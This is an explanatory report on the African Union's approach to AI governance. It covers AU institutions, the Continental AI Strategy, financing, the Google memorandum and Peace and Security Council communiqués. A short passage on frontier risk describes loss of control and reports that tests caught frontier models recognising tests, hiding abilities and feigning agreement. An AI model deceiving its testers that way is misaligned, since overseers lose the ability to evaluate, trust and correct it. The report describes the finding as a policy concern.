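# The African Union in international AI governance and its approach to frontier AI risk

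## Who speaks for Africa on AI, and what frontier risk means

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states with headquarters in Addis Ababa. It replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002 and works on economic integration, peace and security, and human rights. In July 2024 its Executive Council of ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, and the AU has since urged member states to coordinate their positions for international talks on AI.

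In those talks, AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Much of the African interest in it concerns access to computing power, data and skills, as well as to systems that work in African languages. Another part concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and the very large harm that such systems might cause or help someone to cause. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build these systems. African states use them and live with their effects, but have had little say in their design.

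### The AU bodies that deal with AI

The Constitutive Act, the African Union's founding treaty, makes the Assembly of heads of state and government the Union's supreme organ. The Assembly sets common policies and adopts the budget. It decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. In February 2026 it named Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. A champion promotes a subject among fellow leaders but cannot make rules on it.

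The Executive Council, usually made up of foreign ministers, ranks below the Assembly and meets at least twice a year. The Constitutive Act lets it decide policy in fields including science, technology and communications, so the Continental AI Strategy went to the Council for endorsement.

The Specialized Technical Committee on Communication and ICT brings together the ministers responsible for those subjects. It can prepare a policy and send it to the Executive Council, but cannot legislate. An AU meeting notice, *The 5th Ordinary Session of the Specialized Technical Committee on Communication* (2023), lists its tasks, which include common African "e-strategies" and frameworks for harmonising ICT regulation. Lesotho chaired the committee in July 2026.

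The AU Commission is the Union's secretariat. It drafts proposals, carries out decisions and represents the Union within the mandate that the Assembly and the Executive Council give it. Two of its departments matter most for AI. The Infrastructure and Energy department handles digital policy and published the Continental AI Strategy. The Political Affairs, Peace and Security department, a merger of two older departments according to the African Union Commission's *Handbook for Standardising and Enhancing the Working Documents*, works with the Peace and Security Council. The Commission therefore deals with AI both as a development and infrastructure issue and as a conflict issue, with different officials drafting the texts on each.

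The Peace and Security Council is the AU's standing decision-making body on conflict. Fifteen member states sit on it at a time. It can take up AI where it affects peace and security, a link the Council has interpreted broadly, but it has no general authority over how member states regulate software companies or public services.

AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, is based near Johannesburg and runs programmes. In its AI roadmap of February 2025, it calls itself the AU's "technical implementation arm" and presents the roadmap as a complement to the Continental AI Strategy, with steps and timelines up to 2030. The roadmap was produced by a panel of experts on emerging technologies, which the chair of the AU Commission first appointed in 2016. One passage calls the roadmap itself a "Continental Strategy", which can mislead because the Strategy that the Executive Council endorsed is a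 separate document from 2024.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is separate from the AU Commission. Its eleven members serve in a personal capacity and monitor how states respect the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. They can examine complaints, order studies and adopt resolutions. Their resolutions can influence how lawyers and courts read the Charter, but do not by themselves change national law.

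### What an AU text can oblige a state to do

On paper, the AU can issue a regulation that looks much like a European Union (EU) one. An early version of its *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* allows both bodies to issue regulations, which apply in all member states, and directives, which set an objective and let each government choose the means. Regulations and directives take effect 30 days after publication in the Union's official journal unless the decision sets another date, and a state that ignores them risks sanctions. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions are not binding and are meant to "guide and harmonise the viewpoints of Member States".

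The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) works as guidance. The AU announced it in the language of encouragement, writing that the Executive Council had "endorsed" the text and that it "calls for unified national approaches". The same rules of procedure do let the Assembly punish a state that fails, without good cause, to comply with the Union's "decisions and policies", and a broad reading of "policies" might include a strategy. But the Assembly would first have to set a deadline and state when sanctions would begin, and the announcement contains neither.

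A communiqué is harder to classify. It records what the Peace and Security Council decided at a meeting, and under the Council's founding protocol member states agree to accept and implement its decisions. How much each paragraph requires depends on its verb and on whom it addresses. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) on AI, adopted on 16 April, "directs" the AU Commission, which serves the Council, to explore a centre of excellence. It "requests" member states to speed up their work on the Strategy, with no deadline or penalty.

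A Common African Position is an agreed text that member states are meant to defend together in international negotiations. The AU Commission's statutes task it with drafting these positions and coordinating governments while they negotiate. The best-known one concerns reform of the UN Security Council, and the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that the Assembly reaffirmed it in February 2026. Common positions have political force but are not legally binding, so a government that departs from one may annoy its neighbours but breaks no law. The common position on AI is still in preparation, and in April 2026 the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to finish it faster.

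Only a treaty creates firm obligations under international law, and only for the states that ratify it. Ratification can be slow. The AU Assembly adopted the Malabo Convention, which covers cybersecurity and personal data protection, in 2014, but it did not enter into force until 2023, after a fifteenth state had ratified it. The AU has not adopted a treaty on AI.

Unlike all of these, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it became law in every EU country without each parliament having to pass it. Regulators can fine companies that break it, and the EU's court can rule against a government that fails to apply it. The AU's Constitutive Act also provides for a Court of Justice, but that court has never opened. Milestone Documents' *Constitutive Act of the African Union* states that the AU "lacks the enforcement authority of the European Union". An African company or ministry has to follow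 only the parts of the Continental AI Strategy that its own government has written into national law.

### The African Union and the African Group

At the United Nations, "the African Group" means the 54 African states that belong to the UN, not the AU. The AU has one more member, the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, which claims Western Sahara and has no UN seat.

The Group is a caucus of governments. Its members agree on a position in New York or Geneva, and one of them delivers it. The AU itself has observer missions in both cities, which can speak and circulate papers but cannot vote. They also do much of the Group's practical secretariat work, such as convening coordination meetings and passing on texts from Addis Ababa.

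After the AU agrees on the text of an African position, the African Group in the city hosting the negotiations may or may not take it up. Each ambassador then negotiates and votes on instructions from their national capital, so a country can join the consensus in Addis Ababa and soften its position in Geneva, where it faces other pressures. The process is shorter in the G20, a group of large economies, because the AU has held its own seat there since 2023.

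A speech at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, shows how the roles overlap. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the plenary, Lesotho's deputy prime minister, Nthomeng Majara, aligned her country with the African Group and with the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries. She then spoke in her national capacity and mentioned that Lesotho chaired the AU's ministerial committee on communications. The statement was formally Lesotho's, but a listener could easily have taken it for the AU's.

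African states often agree on common positions shortly before a negotiation. The Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Calls for a United African Voice at WSIS+20* describes an online meeting to finish guidelines for AU member states ahead of UN talks in New York in December 2025. Lesotho opened the meeting as committee chair. The New York talks reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that began in Geneva in 2003.

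The African Telecommunications Union, a separate intergovernmental body, also prepares African proposals for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. *Lesotho Calls for a United African Voice on Digital Transformation* (2026), from Lesotho's national news agency, LENA, reports that the country asked a conference of the African union in July to support a voluntary framework for "AI-ready" data, for discussion at the ITU's conference in Doha. An African proposal on AI can thus reach a UN agency without passing through the Peace and Security Council or the people who wrote the Continental AI Strategy.

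### Frontier AI and extreme risk

The term "frontier AI" describes a system's capability relative to others of its time, regardless of how it is used. A system that counted as frontier AI in 2024 may therefore be ordinary two years later, and cheap enough to run almost anywhere. A program that reads X-rays is not frontier AI, however good it is, because it does only one thing.

Extreme risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Official lists of AI risks usually include harms such as bias in a loan decision, a faked video of a candidate or the loss of call-centre jobs. These can do serious damage, but they would be extreme only on a far larger scale. People who study extreme risk mostly discuss two kinds of misuse and one kind of failure.

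The first of these is biological misuse. A capable model might help someone without specialist training to obtain, alter or spread a dangerous pathogen by finding the relevant papers, explaining the laboratory steps and correcting mistakes. The fear is that knowledge that once took years to acquire would become available on request. The need for materials and practical skill still limits what a person can do, and experts disagree about how much a model reduces that limit.

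The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gave delegates in Geneva an example from a few months earlier. In spring 2026, a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that had run five million times without anyone catching it. Defenders can use such discoveries to repair software, but attackers can use them to break in, and Ressa said nobody in the room could guarantee which side would win. Companies have released stronger models since. Hospitals and banks in countries that build no AI run on the same kinds of software, often with fewer staff to install repairs.

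Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. It can happen without a malicious user, if training leaves a model with aims slightly different from those its developers intended and the model acts on them with access to computers, money or other software. If the model can also hide what it is doing, its operators may notice late or not at all. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the Panel's other co-chair, told the Dialogue that there were still "no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. He added that tests had shown frontier models recognising when they were being tested, hiding abilities and pretending to agree with the tester.

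Those findings mean that testing is less reliable, since a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. The findings do not show that a catastrophic loss of control is likely, or when it might happen. The Panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, published the findings on which they could all agree. Ressa called these "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

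### Why Geneva matters

Several of the organisations that turn general ideas about technology into detailed rules are based in Geneva. The ITU, the UN Human Rights Council, the UN human rights office and the World Health Organization are all there. States also meet in the city to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Outside the UN system, Geneva hosts the World Trade Organization and the two large international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The General Assembly and the Security Council meet in New York, and UNESCO, which adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, is in Paris.

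Most texts on AI from these places do not bind anyone at first. Typically, engineers and officials agree on a technical standard, such as a method for testing a system's security, which companies may ignore. If a government then writes the standard into a licence or a public contract, any company that wants the business has to comply. At the Dialogue, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, urged governments to set evaluation requirements and give public AI contracts only to firms that have met them. Trade law adds some pressure, because World Trade Organization members have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these are suitable. A country's regulations may therefore come to include standards it had no part in drafting.

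Political declarations can also create institutions. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments with no legal force, which called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. A later resolution set their terms, and by July 2026 the panel was presenting its first report to governments in Geneva. A declaration can also lead to a treaty, though many have not. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not a treaty, but it supplied much of the content of the two binding covenants that states adopted in 1966.

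UN officials plan to hold the next Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. In June, Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva, following those in France and India, so African missions in Geneva will be dealing with AI again within weeks of the Dialogue.

### The AU's main steps on AI

- October 2019: Communications ministers adopt the Sharm el-Sheikh Declaration, which creates an AU working group on AI.
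- February 2021: The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights calls for a study of AI and human rights in its Resolution 473.
- November 2023: The ministers' committee on communication and ICT takes up a draft framework for a continental strategy.
- June 2024: The same committee approves the draft Strategy at an extraordinary session.
- June 2024: The Peace and Security Council adopts a communiqué on AI at its 1214th meeting.
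- July 2024: The Executive Council endorses the Continental AI Strategy in Accra.
- February 2025: AUDA-NEPAD issues its AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030.
- March 2025: The Peace and Security Council returns to AI at ministerial level, at its 1267th meeting.
- May 2025: Ethiopia and the AU Commission hold a high-level policy dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa.
- February 2026: The Assembly names Abiy Ahmed as AI champion and includes new technologies in the AU's theme for 2027.
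- April 2026: The Peace and Security Council asks the Commission to speed up the Common African Position on AI.

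## The view that AI is first a matter of development and sovereignty

The AU Commission treats AI mainly as a development issue. It thinks the greatest risks for Africa are being left out of the technology or depending on systems that others built for other places. The Continental AI Strategy, the Commission's fundraising and its February 2026 agreement with Google are all based on that judgement.

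### The case for putting development first

AI needs electricity, internet connections, data, trained people and a lot of computing power, and Africa is short of all of them. In the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), the Commission put internet use on the continent at 40% in 2023, double the 2015 level, citing the ITU. It also cited the website Data Center Map, which listed 5,364 larger data centres worldwide in 2023. Africa had 1.8% of them, or fewer than a hundred, but about 15% of the world's people. The Commission estimated that these centres met around a tenth of African demand.

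The Strategy gives no figure for Africa's share of the world's computing power. Its closest statistic is that 30 countries held all of the world's supercomputers in 2023. Africa's share of the computing used for AI is probably well below 1.8%, because that figure comes from a count of buildings, which treats a room of ordinary servers the same as a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. All the sites of that size are on other continents.

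A country without these things can still buy AI from abroad. The Commission doubts that this will serve Africans well, since applications developed elsewhere are likely to miss local conditions, and generative models built around English reflect the outlook of the countries that made them. Farming is an example. Agriculture employs roughly 45–60% of the workforce, with output per worker several times lower than in advanced economies, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study that draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries. An advisory service that reached farmers by phone in their own language could raise output. It would need soil maps, weather records and market prices, much of which nobody has digitised, and commercial models handle most African languages poorly. Smallholders can rarely pay for such a service, so a foreign company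 has little reason to build it.

Dependence also carries political risks. In the Strategy, the Commission warned that outside influence, through AI developed elsewhere, could undermine national sovereignty and civil liberties. It noted that a handful of companies already hold most of the data on Africa's population. The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, similarly warned in *SC Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025) that African states could be left without digital industries of their own. In *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, Ochieng (2025) reported that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, told the summit in Kigali, "Africa must not be just a market for AI but an active player." Ndiongue (2026), in *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*, described the challenge as keeping the digital transition from reproducing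 forms of economic dependence already found in other sectors.

People who care more about safety than growth also have a reason to support the Commission's position, because a regulator cannot enforce rules on a system its staff cannot examine. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), a survey by a technology publication, counted 35 African countries with data protection laws but found few regulators with the technical capacity to audit an algorithm. Engineers, computers and reliable funding would help regulators build that capacity as much as they would help start-ups. A government that put safety before development might lack the staff to do the safety work.

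The Commission's estimates of what Africa stands to gain are much less convincing. It cited the consultancy PwC for the claim that AI could be worth as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa, which it equated with 6% of African GDP. Those figures cannot both be right, because the Strategy elsewhere puts the continent's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is about 44% of that. Another estimate, of $110 billion to $220 billion a year, is based on a global forecast by McKinsey and the assumption that Africa captures 5% of the total. The Commission conceded that evidence on AI's economic impact in Africa "is lacking". The argument about dependence still stands, but a finance minister deciding between a data centre and a hospital would need better estimates.

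Others in Africa share the Commission's priorities. Yilma and Wodajo (2026), in *Strategy as governance*, found "considerable emphasis" on the opportunities of AI across recent national and continental African policies.

### How the Commission drafted the Strategy

In 2019, communications ministers asked for an AU working group on AI to study a common African stance, a continent-wide training framework and a think tank that could recommend projects. In 2023, they approved a conceptual framework for an AI strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its next session and told the Commission to speed up work on the full strategy.

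The Commission then moved quickly. In April 2024 it held online consultations on AI's benefits and risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and international cooperation, and it had a draft ready for validation in May. The ministers and the Executive Council had backed the Strategy by 19 July, but the Commission did not publish it until 9 August, according to CoinGeek's *African Union launches continental AI strategy to create jobs, fuel innovation*.

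A task force guided the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, with members from AU departments and agencies, the AU working group on AI, Africa's regional economic communities (blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa), UNESCO and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) credits UNESCO with "Technical and Financial support" in its acknowledgements, while the final version mentions only technical support. The change may have been only editorial, but it removed the indication that outside money had helped produce a strategy for African self-reliance.

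### What the Strategy contains

The Strategy's summary sets out five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, fostering cooperation and stimulating investment. The main text adds governance as a sixth. Fifteen action areas follow, which the chapters group like this:

| Chapter | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | Laws, regulation and oversight bodies |
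| Benefits | Public services; priority sectors such as farming, health and education; private companies; start-ups |
| Capabilities | Data and computing; skills; research; reliable information and media literacy |
| Risks | Inclusion and diversity; safety and security |
| Investment | Public and private funding |
| Cooperation | Among African states; with other regions; in global AI governance |

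Eight of the fifteen areas concern benefits or capabilities, and two fall under risks. This count is only a rough measure of the Commission's priorities, because the governance chapter also deals with preventing harm.

The Commission calls its approach to governance "multi-tiered", with work for national governments, regional bodies and the AU. Governments should first enforce, and where necessary amend, the laws many already have in areas such as data protection, consumer rights, competition and cybersecurity. With help from the AU and the regional communities, they should then look for gaps, such as missing protections for gig workers or the lack of an approval process for AI medical devices. National AI strategies set the direction, impact assessments test particular systems, and African-led research tracks new risks and whether the rules work. Starting from existing law is sensible where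 regulators are few, and the OECD workshop reached much the same conclusion two years later.

The Commission also proposed creating independent national bodies to oversee the use of AI and give people a way to seek redress, and an Advisory Board to support the AU and its members with research and technical help. A regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. As proposed, this board would resemble a licensing authority for powerful AI, but the companies that train the largest models work outside Africa, and the Strategy gives the board no way to make them apply.

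The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030, after preparations in 2024. Phase 1 covers the groundwork in 2025 and 2026: governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training, the Advisory Board and a set of centres of excellence. The Commission is due to review progress in 2027. The Strategy's "core projects" begin with Phase 2 in 2028, almost four years after the Executive Council endorsed the Strategy.

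The reviewers will have a hard time judging the Strategy's success, because few of its actions come with a number or a deadline. An exception is a pair of forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa", to be held between 2025 and 2030. The Commission did plan an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard, and it expects member states to report on their budgets and targets.

### National strategies

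Under the Strategy, member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for putting it into practice, mainly by adopting AI strategies of their own. The Commission counted six countries with a stand-alone strategy in 2024. By October 2025 there were at least fifteen, according to African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025). The newest reliable count, in the OECD study, uses information up to April 2026. Its table lists 17 countries with adopted strategies, though it also lists Lesotho as still working on one. So 16 or 17 of the AU's 55 members, less than a third, have a national AI strategy.

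Part of the rise since 2024 comes from different ways of counting. The OECD dates Tunisia's strategy to 2022 and Ghana's to 2023, yet the Commission included neither in its count of six. Several governments had also begun drafting before the AU finished its Continental AI Strategy. The AU's strategy may have sped up some of this work, but it does not explain the whole increase.

More African countries are preparing national AI strategies or policies, some of them slowly. By 30 November, Gabonese officials and development partners had reviewed a draft strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). South Africa, one of the continent's largest economies, had to start again after its draft policy collapsed. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", and the new draft may not appear until March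 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*).

Countries that have a strategy may also still be some way from carrying it out. Tech Labari found that most national strategies had no indicators or reporting systems for tracking progress, and that governments often wrote ethical language into their policies without turning it into binding rules. Officials at the OECD workshop complained of unstable funding, shortages of skilled staff and ministries that did not coordinate. The Commission wants development to fix these weaknesses, but for now they limit what its Strategy can achieve.

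### New plans, meetings and councils

Communications ministers approved the African Digital Compact in June 2024, at the same session as the draft Strategy. The Compact sets out a common African position on digital policy, including AI.

AUDA-NEPAD followed in February 2025 with its roadmap for 2025–2030. The roadmap's five pillars are human capital, infrastructure and data, the conditions for developing and using AI, partnerships and investment, and governance and monitoring. The agency wants countries to set up regulatory structures, run pilot projects and expand AI education up to 2027, then scale up what has worked from 2028 to 2030. The roadmap's stated aims include "economic sovereignty", job creation and digital trade. It fits the Strategy's timetable fairly well but duplicates some of its structures, with another advisory council and another monitoring dashboard.

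The Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in Kigali in April 2025, produced the Africa Declaration on AI and endorsed an Africa AI Council. According to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, the Council was conceived by Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments with companies and other partners. The Council is not an AU organ, though the AU's infrastructure commissioner sits on Smart Africa's board.

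The Council took a year to get started. Smart Africa announced it in Rabat in February 2025 and planned to unveil all 15 members in Kigali two months later, TechAfrica News (2025) reported. But the call for nominations stayed open until September. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, formally set up the Council in November, according to allAfrica's sponsored article *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The Council first met in person in March 2026, according to Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026).

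The AU was meanwhile trying to make AI a higher priority for its members. At the Addis Ababa policy dialogue in May 2025, it declared AI a strategic priority for the continent. Abiy Ahmed's appointment as AI champion in February 2026 brought the subject to the level of heads of government. The Commission had recommended such steps in the Strategy, including holding policy dialogues and putting AI on the agenda of AU summits. These steps cost little, and they may matter if they persuade presidents to spend money on AI.

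African presidents seem more interested in AI than they were, above all in infrastructure. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) described how talk among African governments had moved from ethics, digital literacy and start-ups to cloud services, sovereign data and regional computing capacity. AI "took centre stage" when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026.

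### Who pays

The Commission wrote in the Strategy that African AI should "primarily rely on" investment by African governments and companies, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities", but admitted that finance from Africa's private sector was still insignificant. It also planned to seek money from development banks, foreign governments, global companies and philanthropists, partly for a regional fund for responsible AI.

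Proposals have grown since then, and the largest is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund in the Kigali declaration. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* groups it with other "ambitious actions" from the summit, such as the African technology company Cassava's plans for more computing capacity. In September 2025 the South Centre still described an "AI for Africa Fund" as under exploration, although it may have meant a different fund. It is unclear whether anyone has set up the Kigali fund or paid into it.

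In its roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD recommended an AU AI Investment Fund to support research, infrastructure and entrepreneurs, but provided no money for it. In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina proposed another fund, which would hold $10 billion and anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Adesina is a former president of the African Development Bank and cannot commit its money.

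The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) have made more progress with a smaller plan. They launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026, aiming to raise $1 billion a year for ten years. In October, UNDP (2026) announced that the partners were moving "from launch to delivery". They will begin with five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027, first studying where AI could raise productivity and then preparing projects for investors. The announcement mentions no payments and invites governments, development banks, private investors and philanthropies to join, so a large part of the $10 billion still has to be raised. The bank expects AI adoption across the continent to add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, but the initiative would contribute only part of that adoption.

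National budgets offer limited help, although Kenya is an exception, with a budget that Tech Labari put at $1.1 billion alongside major foreign investment. The publication found that only a few governments have set aside multi-year funding for AI. Most depend on donors or on general technology budgets that officials can easily divert. Donors are also becoming less reliable because development aid is falling, according to the OECD.

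Foreign money already supports a good deal of African work on AI, including work that the Commission wants to build on. Canadian and Swedish development agencies fund the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the Commission named in the Strategy as an organisation that should help implement it. Britain supports Masakhane, a network of researchers that has built open benchmarks for more than 100 African languages. These projects have made AI more useful to Africans, and the risk in relying on foreign funding is that a donor may withdraw it. AI systems need monitoring, maintenance and retraining long after a pilot ends, and the officials in Nairobi reported that stable funding often runs out at this stage.

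The Commission responds that outside finance should supplement African investment, and that governments should declare AI a national priority and use that to attract domestic companies. It has also promised a financing strategy. This sequence is reasonable for a continent with little capital to spare, but it depends on African money eventually arriving, and most of the large sums announced since 2024 have no named African funder.

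### The agreement with Google

On 17 February 2026 the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google. The African Union (2026) presented the agreement as a step towards "Africa's sovereign digital capacity". It covers AI and cloud infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups and "policy, governance, and responsible AI frameworks". Google is offering free access to its Gemini Pro model and to NotebookLM, a research tool, with support for languages such as Amharic. It also aims to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030, and announced an AI course for African public officials. The Commission gave no financial figure in its statement.

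Critics could reasonably doubt that this leads to sovereignty. Students who learn on Gemini will tend to keep using it. A ministry that builds its services on Google's cloud will find it expensive to leave, and Google may later charge for products that are free today. In the Strategy, the Commission itself had complained about how much data on Africans a few companies hold.

The part of the agreement on policy is even more awkward, because Google will help train officials who might propose measures that affect it, and will work with the Commission on governance frameworks. According to the OECD, African governments have few ways to influence AI that foreign companies run from abroad. They can tax the revenue those companies earn locally or set conditions for entering the market, and either measure could apply to Google. The training may not be biased, but a government would be wise to get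 its advice on regulating Google from someone else.

The Commission replies that the partnership goes "beyond mere technology adoption" and follows priorities that the AU had already set. Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, pointed to the Continental AI Strategy as the framework for how Africa will develop and govern AI. Charles Murito, who signed for Google, spoke of moving "from digital access to digital agency". Both statements imply that sovereignty is the ability to make one's own choices. A country can have that ability without making every chip and model at home, and turning down free training would leave it with fewer people able to make those choices well.

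There is some evidence for this view. The OECD study concluded that it was not viable for most African countries to buy everything or to build everything. Egypt has built Karnak, an Arabic language model that it uses in public administration and has released for others to adapt. Nigeria is developing Atlas, which covers its three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. It decided that training a frontier-scale model would probably be a poor use of its money, and is putting more effort into good data and into models for particular fields such as farming, health and law. The OECD found that much of AI's value comes from applications like these.

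That finding supports the Commission's case for development more than its case for sovereignty. If farmers and clinics can benefit without an African frontier model, the most expensive parts of the sovereignty agenda become less urgent. But the applications will often run on a foreign company's model or servers, so the dependence that worries the Commission will continue. Choosing a different partner would not end that dependence. Tunisia is building cloud infrastructure with China's Huawei, and even an African-owned data centre needs advanced chips, whose supply depends on a few suppliers and on geopolitics. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, treats the EU, the United States and China alike as outside influences on African policy.

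Whether the Google agreement strengthens African control will depend on practical terms, including where Google stores data from African schools and ministries, whether a ministry can take its data to another supplier, and who owns the tools that African researchers build with Google's help. The Commission's announcement does not include any of these terms.

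## The Peace and Security Council's view of AI

The Peace and Security Council shares the AU Commission's worry about foreign control of data and computing, but it looks at AI mainly as a factor in war, terrorism and the stability of governments. The Commission's chair, Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, made this argument to the Council in March 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa*, Youssouf (2025) called AI a "strategic tool" that could help African states predict conflicts and counter terrorism, but warned that, "left unchecked", it would worsen existing threats through disinformation, cyberattacks and even autonomous weapons.

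The Council has held three meetings on AI in general, in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026, and adopted a communiqué at each.

### The meetings of 2024 and 2025

The first, the Council's 1214th meeting, was part of its twentieth-anniversary commemorations. In 2022 the Council had already requested a study of emerging technologies and new media, and in January 2024 it had adopted a common African position on how international law applies in cyberspace. With the approaching UN Summit of the Future in mind, the Council called for a Global Compact on AI and asked the Commission to prepare an African position "expeditiously".

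In 2024 the Council mostly wanted officials to start using AI in mediation, post-conflict reconstruction, cybersecurity and early warning. The threats it named were false information, attacks on digital systems and military uses that might break the law. It asked the AU Commission for rules on AI in military operations and a study of AI's effects on peace, democracy and development. It also assigned the special rapporteur on cyberspace at the AU's Commission on International Law to prepare a separate common position on AI in armed conflict.

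Nine months later, the Commission had set up the advisory group the Council had requested. The group first met on 6 March 2025, two weeks before the Council took up AI again. The study, the military rules and the broader common position were still outstanding.

Foreign ministers attended the second meeting, the 1267th, on 20 March 2025. Morocco chaired the Council that month in place of The Gambia, and the AI session was added to the programme late, according to the *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025) from Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council. This time the Council paid more attention to armed groups and wanted to raise awareness of how they might misuse AI, particularly military AI. Its other requests included an AU Watch Centre to track AI developments, a Pan-African academy and a yearly meeting to consolidate Africa's position on AI governance.

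Amani Africa criticised the Council for making new requests without following up on earlier ones. The communiqué did not mention the study, the military rules or the six-monthly reports that the Council had requested in 2024. It also did not mention the Continental AI Strategy, which the Executive Council had endorsed eight months before. As a result, a Commission official with a small budget could not tell from the communiqué whether the Council still wanted the military rules or had dropped them.

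In November 2025, a workshop in Kigali adopted a roadmap for bringing AI into the early warning work that the AU shares with Africa's regional blocs. The advisory group met in Nairobi in December to plan its work. But Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the April meeting, still listed the watch centre and the training programmes among the decisions to follow up.

### The communiqué of April 2026

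Ethiopia chaired the third meeting, the Council's 1339th, on 16 April 2026, two months after the Assembly had made its prime minister the AU's champion for AI. The director of the Ethiopian AI Institute briefed the ministers, and the Council planned to visit the institute the next day. Ethiopia's own ambitions probably explain much of the timing. Its foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, told the meeting that AI was no longer "a distant innovation", according to the state news agency's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (ENA, 2026).

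The table follows the Council's main requests through the three communiqués.

| Subject | June 2024 | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of AI's effects | Requested | Not mentioned | Commission to finish it faster |
| Common position on peace, security, democracy and development | Requested | Requested again | Commission to finish it faster |
| Rules for military AI | Requested | Not mentioned | Request not repeated |
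| African charter on AI | None | Commission to draft one | Support for "frameworks/charter", with no drafter named |
| Monitoring | Advisory group to report every six months | AU Watch Centre | Periodic reports, with no interval |
| African AI fund | None | Requested | Commission to set it up faster |
| Centre of excellence | None | For threat assessment and capacity | Commission to explore one for research, policy and capacity |

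The Council's broadest demand in 2026 was for "AI sovereignty in the entire AI ecosystem", a phrase it did not define. Taken literally, it would cover chips, electricity, data, models and applications. Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity by Amani Africa's count, and no African state could meet that standard soon, so the demand works better as a statement of direction than as a policy.

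The AU Peace and Security Council supported regulating AI through African rules or a charter in line with international humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control". International humanitarian law governs armed conflict. Among other things, it requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. Meaningful human control means that a person keeps real judgement over a machine's decisions, above all the decision to use force. A commander who approves a list of targets every few seconds is technically in control but may exercise little judgement. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for years over how much judgement is needed, and the Council did not propose an answer.

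The Council also backed industrial policies that support keeping data in Africa, transferring technology and disclosing source code, the instructions that programmers write. Engineers can read the code of ordinary software, such as a drone's navigation system, to look for faults or hidden functions. Reading the code of a large AI model is much less informative, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The Council mentioned neither weights nor training data. It said it wanted source code for "digital catchup", which suggests that it was thinking more about industry than safety. Foreign companies would resist disclosure, and some trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, limit governments' power to demand source code as a condition of sale.

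The proposed fund would pay for infrastructure and start-ups, with particular support for companies run by young people. The Council gave no amount and did not explain how the fund would relate to the several others that African bodies have proposed. The plan for the centre of excellence has become vaguer since 2025. The Council first wanted the centre to assess threats, but the 2026 version omits that task. The centre would still help bring AI into the AU's peace and security work.

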